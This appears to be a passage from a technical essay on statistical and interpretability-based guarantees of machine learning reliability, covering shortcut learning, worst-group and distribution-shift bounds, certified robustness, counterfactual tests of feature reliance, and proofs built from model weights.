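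They compared ordinary training of a ResNet50 with *group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the training loss on the group where that loss is highest. Group DRO needs group labels during training but not afterwards. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, and the average weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
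| Ordinary, usual weight decay | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Group DRO, usual weight decay | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary, strong weight decay | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay, adjusted for group size | 93.7 | 90.5 |

With the usual weight decay, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted every group's training images perfectly, so the low worst-group accuracy came from overfitting small groups. On CelebA, group DRO gave no improvement, with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for both methods. Strong weight decay prevented a perfect fit, so fitting some groups better meant fitting others worse, and ordinary training fitted the other groups better than the rare one.

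With strong weight decay, the two methods' average accuracies differ by less than 1 point, but their worst-group accuracies differ by 63 points. A certificate for the average error would hardly distinguish them. Ordinary training with the usual weight decay gives a network with an average error of 2.7%. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training distribution, so by the $e/p$ calculation, a certificate of 2.7% would be consistent with the network misclassifying all of them.

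The adjustment in the last row adds $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant that the team tuned. This term has the form of a complexity penalty, but it only guides training and does not provide a guarantee. A guarantee computed from 56 training examples would be loose. Even for a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 16 points at 95% confidence.

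Held-out examples from each group give a better certificate. With $k$ groups of $m$ examples, the union bound makes the margin $\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/(2m)}$ for all groups at once. For four groups of 500 and $\delta=0.05$, the margin is 6.6 percentage points. A model that gets 15.4% of its worst group wrong, as in the fourth row, would then have a worst-group error of at most 22%. The 22% bound also holds for any mixture of the groups, even one in which most waterbirds are on land. However, rare groups require a large sample. At the training set's proportions, collecting 500 waterbirds on land would take about 43,000 photographs. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by pasting birds onto the backgrounds in balanced proportions for the test set.

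A small worst-group error also limits reliance on the background. In Waterbirds, swapping the background turns a typical image of one group into a typical image of another with the same label, so reliance is at most the sum of the two groups' errors. A worst-group error of at most 22% therefore limits reliance to 44%.

The test can miss shortcuts that were not used to define the groups. If most photographs in all four groups carry a photographer's signature that predicts the label, a model may rely on the signature and still pass. The guarantee also no longer applies if the data within a group change. The land backgrounds were bamboo and broadleaf forests, so the test does not cover a gull in a desert.

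Training with groups can help even when the groups are not exactly right. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the shortcut label "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes unrelated to the shortcut, giving 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the "male" label and 37.8% with ordinary training. Certifying 64 groups with 500 examples each would increase the margin only to 8.5 points but would require 32,000 examples.

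*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound for one shortcut $V$ that is labelled in the training data. The bound covers every distribution in which the link between $V$ and the label changes but the label proportions do not. The method first reweights the training examples so that $V$ and the label are independent. If the labels are balanced and the shortcut is right 95% of the time for each label, each example where the shortcut is wrong counts 19 times as much as one where it is right. A penalty then makes the network's internal representation similar for both values of $V$. If $R$ is the loss on the reweighted distribution and $\tau$ measures the remaining difference, the loss on any distribution the bound covers is below $R+2\tau$.

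The theorem requires that every combination of shortcut and label occur in training and that the representation determine the label. Testing each of the four combinations separately covers the same family of distributions without the condition on the representation, because every distribution in the family is a mixture of those combinations. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason to train in this way than as a certificate. It also gives no protection against a shortcut that has not been annotated in the data.

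### All distributions within a distance

A guarantee can cover unnamed shortcuts if it holds for every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. These distributions form a *ball*, whose radius limits how much the data may change. Sagawa and colleagues note that earlier work on distributionally robust optimisation usually took this approach, and that using a large ball means training the model to handle implausible distributions.

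The effect is visible in the digits whose colour fails on 5% of source images and 50% of target images. Take a model with a source error of 1%. The *total variation distance* is the largest change in the probability of any event, and here it is 0.45. All of the extra probability might fall on the model's mistakes, which raises the limit to 46%. A ball based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence needs a radius of 0.83 nats to contain this target. The worst error $q$ in such a ball of radius $\rho$ is the largest solution of

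$$\mathrm{kl}\big(q\,\|\,L(h)\big)\le\rho ,$$

where kl is the function from the PAC-Bayes theorem.

| What is known about the target | Limit on target error |
|---|---|
| Only the share of images with the wrong colour changes, from 5% to 50% | 10% |
| The KL divergence from the source is at most 0.83 nats | 31% |
| The total variation distance is at most 0.45 | 46% |

All three limits hold for the same model and target. The balls give looser limits because they also cover changes that have nothing to do with colour.

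These formulas also work when an upper limit replaces the unknown source error. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' 1.55% certificate for MNIST becomes 9.7% for every distribution within 0.1 nats of the source distribution. But the radius is an assumption about future data, and the training data cannot confirm it. A radius of 0.01 nats would let the share of wrongly coloured digits rise only from 5% to about 8%.

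The guarantee does not cover a shortcut's failure if that failure requires a larger change in the data than the radius allows. A KL ball of any finite radius also excludes the failure of every shortcut that always works in training, because a distribution that gives positive probability to something impossible in training is infinitely far away. A total variation ball can include such distributions. If colour always matches the label in training but does not match it in 20% of future images, a radius of 0.2 covers the change, and a model with no errors on the training distribution is guaranteed an error rate of at most 20%.

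### Several environments

Training data from several environments can show which correlations are unstable. In the coloured digits from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, colour is right 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other. The best weight for each feature in a logistic classifier is the logarithm of its odds of being right, so the weight for colour changes from 1.39 to 2.20, while the weight for shape is 1.10 in both sets. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for features for which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment, which rules out colour in this example.

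Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when this works. In their model, the label is $y=\pm1$, and some features have the same relation to it in every environment. The other $d_e$ features are unstable. They are Gaussian with mean $y\mu_e$, where $\mu_e$ varies between environments. If the observed input is a linear function of all these features and IRM may choose only linear features, then under mild conditions IRM needs more than $d_e$ environments to exclude the unstable features. With $d_e$ or fewer environments and linearly independent means $\mu_e$, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the IRM condition and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

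Suppose two unstable features each have variance 1, with means $(3y, y)$ in one training environment and $(y, 3y)$ in the other, where $y$ is the label. Their sum has mean $4y$ in both environments, so it looks perfectly invariant. In a third environment with means $(-2y, -2y)$, the sum has mean $-4y$ and predicts the wrong label. Photographs from a few hospitals or cameras can differ in many more ways than there are hospitals or cameras.

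For non-linear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that behaves like the best invariant predictor near the training environments and like an ordinary classifier elsewhere. With 1,000 unstable features, one version differs from the invariant predictor on at most about one in 37 trillion training inputs, so no realistic test on held-out data from those environments could detect the difference. Its error exceeds 97% in an environment far enough from the training ones if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough there.

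Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ordinary training in this setting. Their theorem shows that some bad predictor almost satisfies the objective, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a more direct reason for caution by showing that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances, even on very simple problems with unlimited data, and can then do worse than ordinary training in new environments.

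A guarantee can cover new environments if the tested environments are a random sample from the same population. Suppose a model is fixed, then tested at 20 hospitals drawn at random from a large population, and its error is below 5% at all of them. Ignoring measurement error within each hospital, a binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the model meets the same standard at 86% or more of all hospitals in the population. The i.i.d. assumption now applies to hospitals, so the sample size is 20, however many patients each hospital has. A shortcut that makes the model fail at one hospital in ten would still have about a 12% chance of going undetected.

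### Small changes to the input

In *certified robustness*, a certificate with radius $r$ guarantees that no change of length at most $r$ to a given input alters the model's answer. Future inputs are then examples from $D$ that an adversary may have altered by up to $r$.

The margin and the layers' spectral norms give one such certificate. In a ReLU network whose spectral norms have product $K$, the difference between two class scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}K$ per unit of distance the input moves. Five layers with a norm of 2 each give $K=32$, so a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.22. With ten such layers and the same margin, the radius is 0.007.

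*Randomised smoothing* avoids the product. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p>1/2$ under the noise, it stays the most frequent after any change to the input shorter than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, this limit is 0.58. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and because $p$ has to be estimated by sampling, the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

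A held-out test extends certificates for individual inputs to the distribution as a whole. If 60% of 10,000 test images have a correct answer and a certified radius of at least 0.5, then with 95% confidence so do at least 58.8% of new images from the same distribution. For those images, the answer cannot depend on any pattern that a change of length 0.5 can reverse, which excludes many of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues studied.

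Certificates don't cover most familiar shortcuts, because changing them alters the image too much. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a change to a single value can have a length of up to 1. Replacing grass with sand in half of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 12 if the colour values there shift by 0.3 on average. A certificate with radius 0.5 does cover the removal of a faint mark made of ten pixels that differ by 0.05 in each colour, because that change has a length of only 0.27.

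### Threats in deployment

Real data do not always change in the ways these theorems assume. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan discuss threats to reliability during a model's development and deployment, and as people adapt their practices to it. Drawing on work by Freiesleben and Grote, they list natural shifts in the data, shortcut learning, adversarial attacks and *performativity*, in which using a model changes the data.

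The domain-adaptation theorem gives a guarantee when the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, so their statement that statistical learning theory provides none is too strong if taken literally. In practice they are close to right, because without data from deployment nobody can check that $\lambda$ is small or that a ball is large enough.

Grote and colleagues give the coronavirus as an example of a natural shift, since its mutations made many early symptoms less useful for prediction. They argue that incomplete causal knowledge often makes it hard to tell in advance whether relying on a correlation helps or harms robustness. They expect developers to proceed by trial and error, using outside data, expert knowledge and repeated retraining.

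Performativity is harder to fit into these bounds, because the target distribution depends on which model people use. A financial model can move the market it predicts, and an epidemic forecast can change the lockdown policy that affects later infections. A worst-group or ball guarantee still applies if the resulting distribution lies inside the stated set, but knowing this in advance requires predicting how people will respond. A test on data collected after deployment measures the error under that response, and replacing the model may change the response again.

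Grote and colleagues ask whether, for models trained on much of the internet, anyone can still separate data inside the training distribution from data outside it, or find material the model has not seen. Without a defined source distribution, a developer cannot compute a divergence from it or choose a ball around it.

Even a valid bound on a model's error in deployment does not limit the errors of the people who use it. A clinician combines a prediction with other evidence and may follow the model when it is wrong or overrule it when it is right. A model with a 5% error rate could therefore improve or worsen diagnoses, depending on which cases it gets wrong and how clinicians respond. Grote and colleagues say the ideal way to find out is a randomised clinical trial that tests clinicians' decisions along with the model.

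## Testing reliance directly

The guarantees so far limit how often a model is wrong, so drawing a conclusion about reliance from them required an extra assumption about how the data arose. But a sample can bound reliance directly, because reliance is itself a probability, the chance that a model's answer changes when one feature changes and everything else stays the same.

### Changing one feature

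Take a finished classifier that sorts handwritten digits into low and high, and draw 2,000 fresh images. Make a copy of each with red and green swapped, run the classifier on both versions, and count the pairs with different answers. Each pair scores 0 or 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies just as it does to a test error. With $\delta=0.05$ the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 2{,}000}}=0.027,$$

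or 2.7 percentage points. If 40 answers change, reliance on colour is at most 4.7% for images from that source. The exact binomial calculation lowers this to 2.6%.

The test compares the classifier only with itself, so nobody has to label the images. It also separates a shape model from a colour model even when colour matches the label on every image, a case where error bounds fail completely.

Low reliance on colour does not show that the classifier uses shape, since it might use a watermark instead. Testing for use of shape requires pairs of images in which only the shape changes, for example from a green 3 to a green 8. A classifier that gets both images right must have used something that the edit changed. If it gets both right in 1,900 of 2,000 pairs, the share of pairs in the population that it gets right is at least 92.3%, at 95% confidence.

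These tests require someone to name the feature, change it without changing anything else, and state where the images come from. Testing many features widens the margin only slightly. With 2,000 pairs for each of 100 features, the union bound raises it to 4.4 points. But a feature that nobody has named stays untested, and a result for clear photographs may not hold for photographs taken in fog.

### Faulty edits

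Changing only the feature being tested is the hardest of these requirements. If the recolouring program also blurs the strokes, a model that uses only shape may change its answers, and the test will overstate its reliance on colour. Failing to remove all of the original feature is more dangerous. If replacing grass with sand leaves a green tint on the cow's belly, a model that uses the tint will still answer "cow". Its measured reliance on the background will then be close to zero, even though it uses nothing else.

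Hoeffding's inequality still holds in both cases, but for the edit that the program made and not for the intended one. If $x'$ is the edited image and $x^*$ the image that a perfect edit would have produced, then

$$\Pr[h(x)\ne h(x^*)]\le\Pr[h(x)\ne h(x')]+\Pr[h(x')\ne h(x^*)] .$$

The last term is at most the share of faulty edits. If 5% are faulty, the limit rises from 4.7% to 9.7%. A person can estimate this share by inspecting randomly chosen pairs. If 500 pairs contain no faults, the share is at most 0.6% at 95% confidence. But people cannot see every pattern that a network can use, as Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with altered images showed. If an editing program leaves the same faint trace on every image, every edit is faulty and the inequality gives no guarantee.

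The images used by Shah and colleagues avoid most of this problem. Each has a digit above a photograph, so replacing the photograph changes none of the digit's pixels. Replacing the photographs did not change their networks' answers. If a similar test on 2,000 fresh pairs gave the same result, it would put an upper bound of 0.15% on reliance on the photograph, at 95% confidence. The animal and background in a natural photograph are harder to separate, because the animal casts shadows on the background and reflects light from it.

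### Proofs from the weights

A model's weights determine all its answers, so in principle we could learn everything it relies on by studying them. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used explanations of this kind to prove lower bounds on accuracy.

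The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of four whole numbers, each from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, and they differed only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs was 99.92%.

The team found that the attention head first gives each number a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 whenever the number goes up by one. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. For the list 10, 20, 29, 30, the number 30 gets about 77% of the attention and 29 gets almost all the rest, so the model answers 30. The order of the list and a direct path that bypasses the attention head hardly matter.

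The simplest proof runs the model on every list. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If a model answers correctly on certain simple lists with at most three different numbers, it must also answer correctly on the lists that mix them, so the proof only has to check the simple ones. A still shorter proof groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case within each group. This weakens the bound only slightly if the model gives small numbers little attention. The proof also assumes the worst case for different parts of the model separately.

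| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check only simple lists | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers, bound parts separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without the averaging step | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than 5 points. The third needs 16 times fewer operations than the second and loses 25 more points. Much of that loss comes from combining worst cases that cannot occur together. One part of the model may do worst when the largest number in the list is 12 and another when it is 50, but no list can have both as its largest number. The averaging step reduces this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking each part's worst case.

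Gross and colleagues found that more accurate explanations gave better bounds. Some proofs replace a model's table of attention scores with its strongest pattern. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for models whose true table was closer to that pattern, although in the clearest case this closeness accounted for only 41% of the variation in tightness between models.

Small errors can also make a proof useless. The attention table is a product of four matrices, and approximating each one separately requires assuming that the four errors combine in the worst way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial. Norm-based bounds are loose for much the same reason, because they multiply the norms of the layers' weights.

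These proofs need no sample and no confidence level, because the researchers know all the inputs and can compute the right answer to each. This also means the proofs can rule out wrong rules. For example, a model that always repeated the last number would be right on 25.8% of lists, so a proof of 70% accuracy excludes it. But nobody can list all the possible photographs of cows and camels or write down the rule that labels them.

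Proven accuracy alone does not show how a model works, since the proof that relies on no understanding of the model gives the highest figure. But a short proof gives a high figure only if the weights have the structure that the proof uses. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore grades explanations by such proofs. It takes a tighter bound to reflect a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof to reflect a simpler one.

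### Beyond toy models

Later work has extended these proofs to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo a fixed number. It interpreted each ReLU unit as computing the area of one rectangle under a trigonometric curve, so that the whole layer approximates an integral. A proof can then treat the layer as a formula instead of checking it case by case. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turned competing explanations of the same kind of network into proofs, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs than the earlier explanations did.

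*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that such methods still work only on small models, because verification is hard to scale to modern transformers. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) worked at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on choosing the right closing quotation mark or bracket. The claims he checks include invariance, which is close to zero reliance on a feature over a limited set of inputs. But he first had to remove the model's normalisation layers and replace attention heads with short programs. For brackets, the part extracted from the unaltered model matched that model exactly only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that at this scale researchers have to build a model they can verify, so the proof does not cover a model as its developer trained it.

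*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves a weaker result, that a mechanism found on one input persists under all sufficiently small changes to that input, in synthetic transformers of up to four layers. Replacing one word with another is not a small change of this kind, and the paper does not cover counterfactual tests, so its certificates do not measure reliance in the sense used here.

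### Counting learned features

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and describes it by the features it has learned. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that rewrites the activity in one layer of a model as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features and can often describe what activates them.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, built a bound from the number of features in use. They keep the language model and the autoencoder fixed, run some calibration text, and collect every feature that becomes active at least once. This gives a pool $G$ of $P$ features out of $m$. They then rebuild the layer's activity from features in the pool and measure the loss on $N$ new pieces of text. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the original model $M$ satisfies

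$$L(M)\le\hat L(M_G)+\hat\varepsilon+\eta B+\frac{B}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(\sqrt{D+\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}+\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{4}{\delta}}\right),\qquad D=P\ln\frac{em}{P}.$$

$M_G$ is the model with the rebuilt activity, $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average change in loss that rebuilding causes, $\eta$ is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The authors call $D$ the *Sparse Semantic Dimension*. The table gives their results for 70,000 pieces of text of 32 tokens each, in bits per token at 95% confidence.

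| Model | Calibration texts | Features in the pool | Bound | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6,250 | 24,399 of 24,576 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 1,000 | 24,121 of 24,576 | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6,250 | 16,001 of 16,384 | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 1,000 | 15,852 of 16,384 | 15.42 | 17.97 |

With the smaller calibration set, 32.9% of inputs needed a feature outside GPT-2's pool. This alone adds 5.5 bits and makes the bound vacuous.

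The results do not show that few features are enough. Each text uses few features at a time, but the larger GPT-2 pool contains 99.3% of the dictionary. The penalty for choosing the pool is 7.0 of the bound's 14.84 bits, mostly because the formula estimates the number of possible pools as $(em/P)^P$, which here exceeds the number of all subsets of the dictionary. With the exact number of pools of this size, the penalty falls to 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3, provided the size is fixed in advance. The number of distinct features is also a poor sign of learned structure, since random tokens activated fewer of them in GPT-2 than English text did (22,901 against 24,390).

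Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the model's loss would give a tighter bound, with a margin of about 0.08 bits for GPT-2. They defend their method as an explanation. In support, they kept the strengths of the active features but assigned them to random dictionary entries, which changed the loss by about 6.5 bits for GPT-2 and 8.5 for Gemma. This shows that the right patterns are needed to rebuild the layer's activity, but a pattern that stands for grass is as necessary as one that stands for a cow if the model uses grass.

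Using only a few features can be a sign that a model relies on a shortcut. On the digits whose colour always matches the label, a model needs only one feature for green and one for red, while recognising ten shapes may take many more.

### Well-separated classes

A bound published in October 2026 measures how well a network's last hidden layer separates the classes. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, divide the training set into five parts and train a second network without one of them. To classify an image from that part, they find the training images to which the second network gives the most similar activity and take a majority vote among their labels. Their bound on the original network's error adds three quantities, each with a margin for sampling:

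- how often the vote is wrong;
- how often the vote and the second network disagree;
- how often the second network and the original disagree, measured on unlabelled images.

At 95% confidence, the certified error of a ResNet-50 was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with test errors of 4.3% and 19.4%. For a small vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the three terms of the bound were 43.7, 20.2 and 35.4 percentage points, which add up to a vacuous 99.3%.

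The vote helps to diagnose the network but makes the certificate looser. The second network never trained on the withheld images, and their labels are available, so anyone can count its mistakes on them directly. It can be wrong only where the vote is wrong or the two disagree, so this count never exceeds the sum of the first two terms.

Göring and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that pushes images of the same class apart in the hidden layers. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards chance. They take this as evidence that good separation between classes causes generalisation. The penalty may have damaged other properties of the hidden layers, but the experiment is better evidence than a correlation.

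A network can also separate the classes well without using core features. Suppose a network trained on the perfectly coloured digits uses only colour. Its hidden layer has one tight cluster for green and one for red, the vote is always right, and the second network learns the same rule. With 50,000 training images and 10,000 unlabelled ones, the certified error would be about 0.5%, the lowest value the formula allows at that size, even though swapping the colours would make every answer wrong.

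The paper also reports certificates on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs for the ImageNet classes. The best was 43.0%, for a classifier that takes the same kind of vote using a network trained on other data. The calculation uses labelled ImageNet-V2 images, so it is a new test on a new source, not a guarantee carried over from the old one. Göring and colleagues state that their bounds do not certify robustness or safety in deployment.

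### Does reliability require interpretability?

Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that no statistical test can establish a model's reliability on its own. Infinitely many models fit any amount of data equally well but disagree about the next case. The success rate on a test set predicts future success only if the data do not change, which the test cannot show. He compares a network to a strange new theory that correctly predicts the winning lottery numbers once, which would not persuade anyone to adopt the theory.

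Scorzato argues that people trust established science because it uses few assumptions to cover many phenomena and states in measurable terms where each model applies. A neural network starts from almost no scientific background. Because nobody knows which details of its training matter, all of them count as assumptions, including the initial weights. In his view, a model is interpretable if its assumptions are simple enough to state and examine. People need not follow every step of the calculation, which they cannot do for a weather simulation either. Without this kind of interpretability, he says, nobody can assess a model's reliability, except where something else checks each output, such as a laboratory test of a drug that a network proposed.

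The opposing view is that adequate testing is enough. Beisbart (2025) supports part of this view in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, although he argues that networks usually do not give scientists explanations. He writes that a good record of predictions is evidence that a network maps inputs to outputs correctly, and that scientists can have this evidence without knowing how the network works.

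Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a model's measured error rate is likely to be from its true error rate, for any distribution, as long as the test examples are independent draws from it. This contradicts Scorzato's claim that nothing follows from assuming an unchanged distribution unless one also assumes something about the distribution itself. A test can therefore establish that a model has a low error rate on a stated source, even if nobody understands the model, and edited pairs can do the same for reliance on a named feature.

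His argument is much stronger when the source may change or when nobody knows which feature to test. Testing a network on recoloured digits, however many, will not reveal that it relies on a watermark. But interpretability in his sense is not enough in these cases either. He admits that even the best scientific theories can fail in circumstances nobody foresaw. Newton's laws passed tests for two centuries before physicists found their limits.

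Researchers can still examine a model's internal features to decide what to test. If one feature seems to respond to a hospital's mark on X-rays, they can remove the mark from 2,000 images and count how many diagnoses change. That count measures the model's reliance on the mark even if the interpretation of the feature was wrong.
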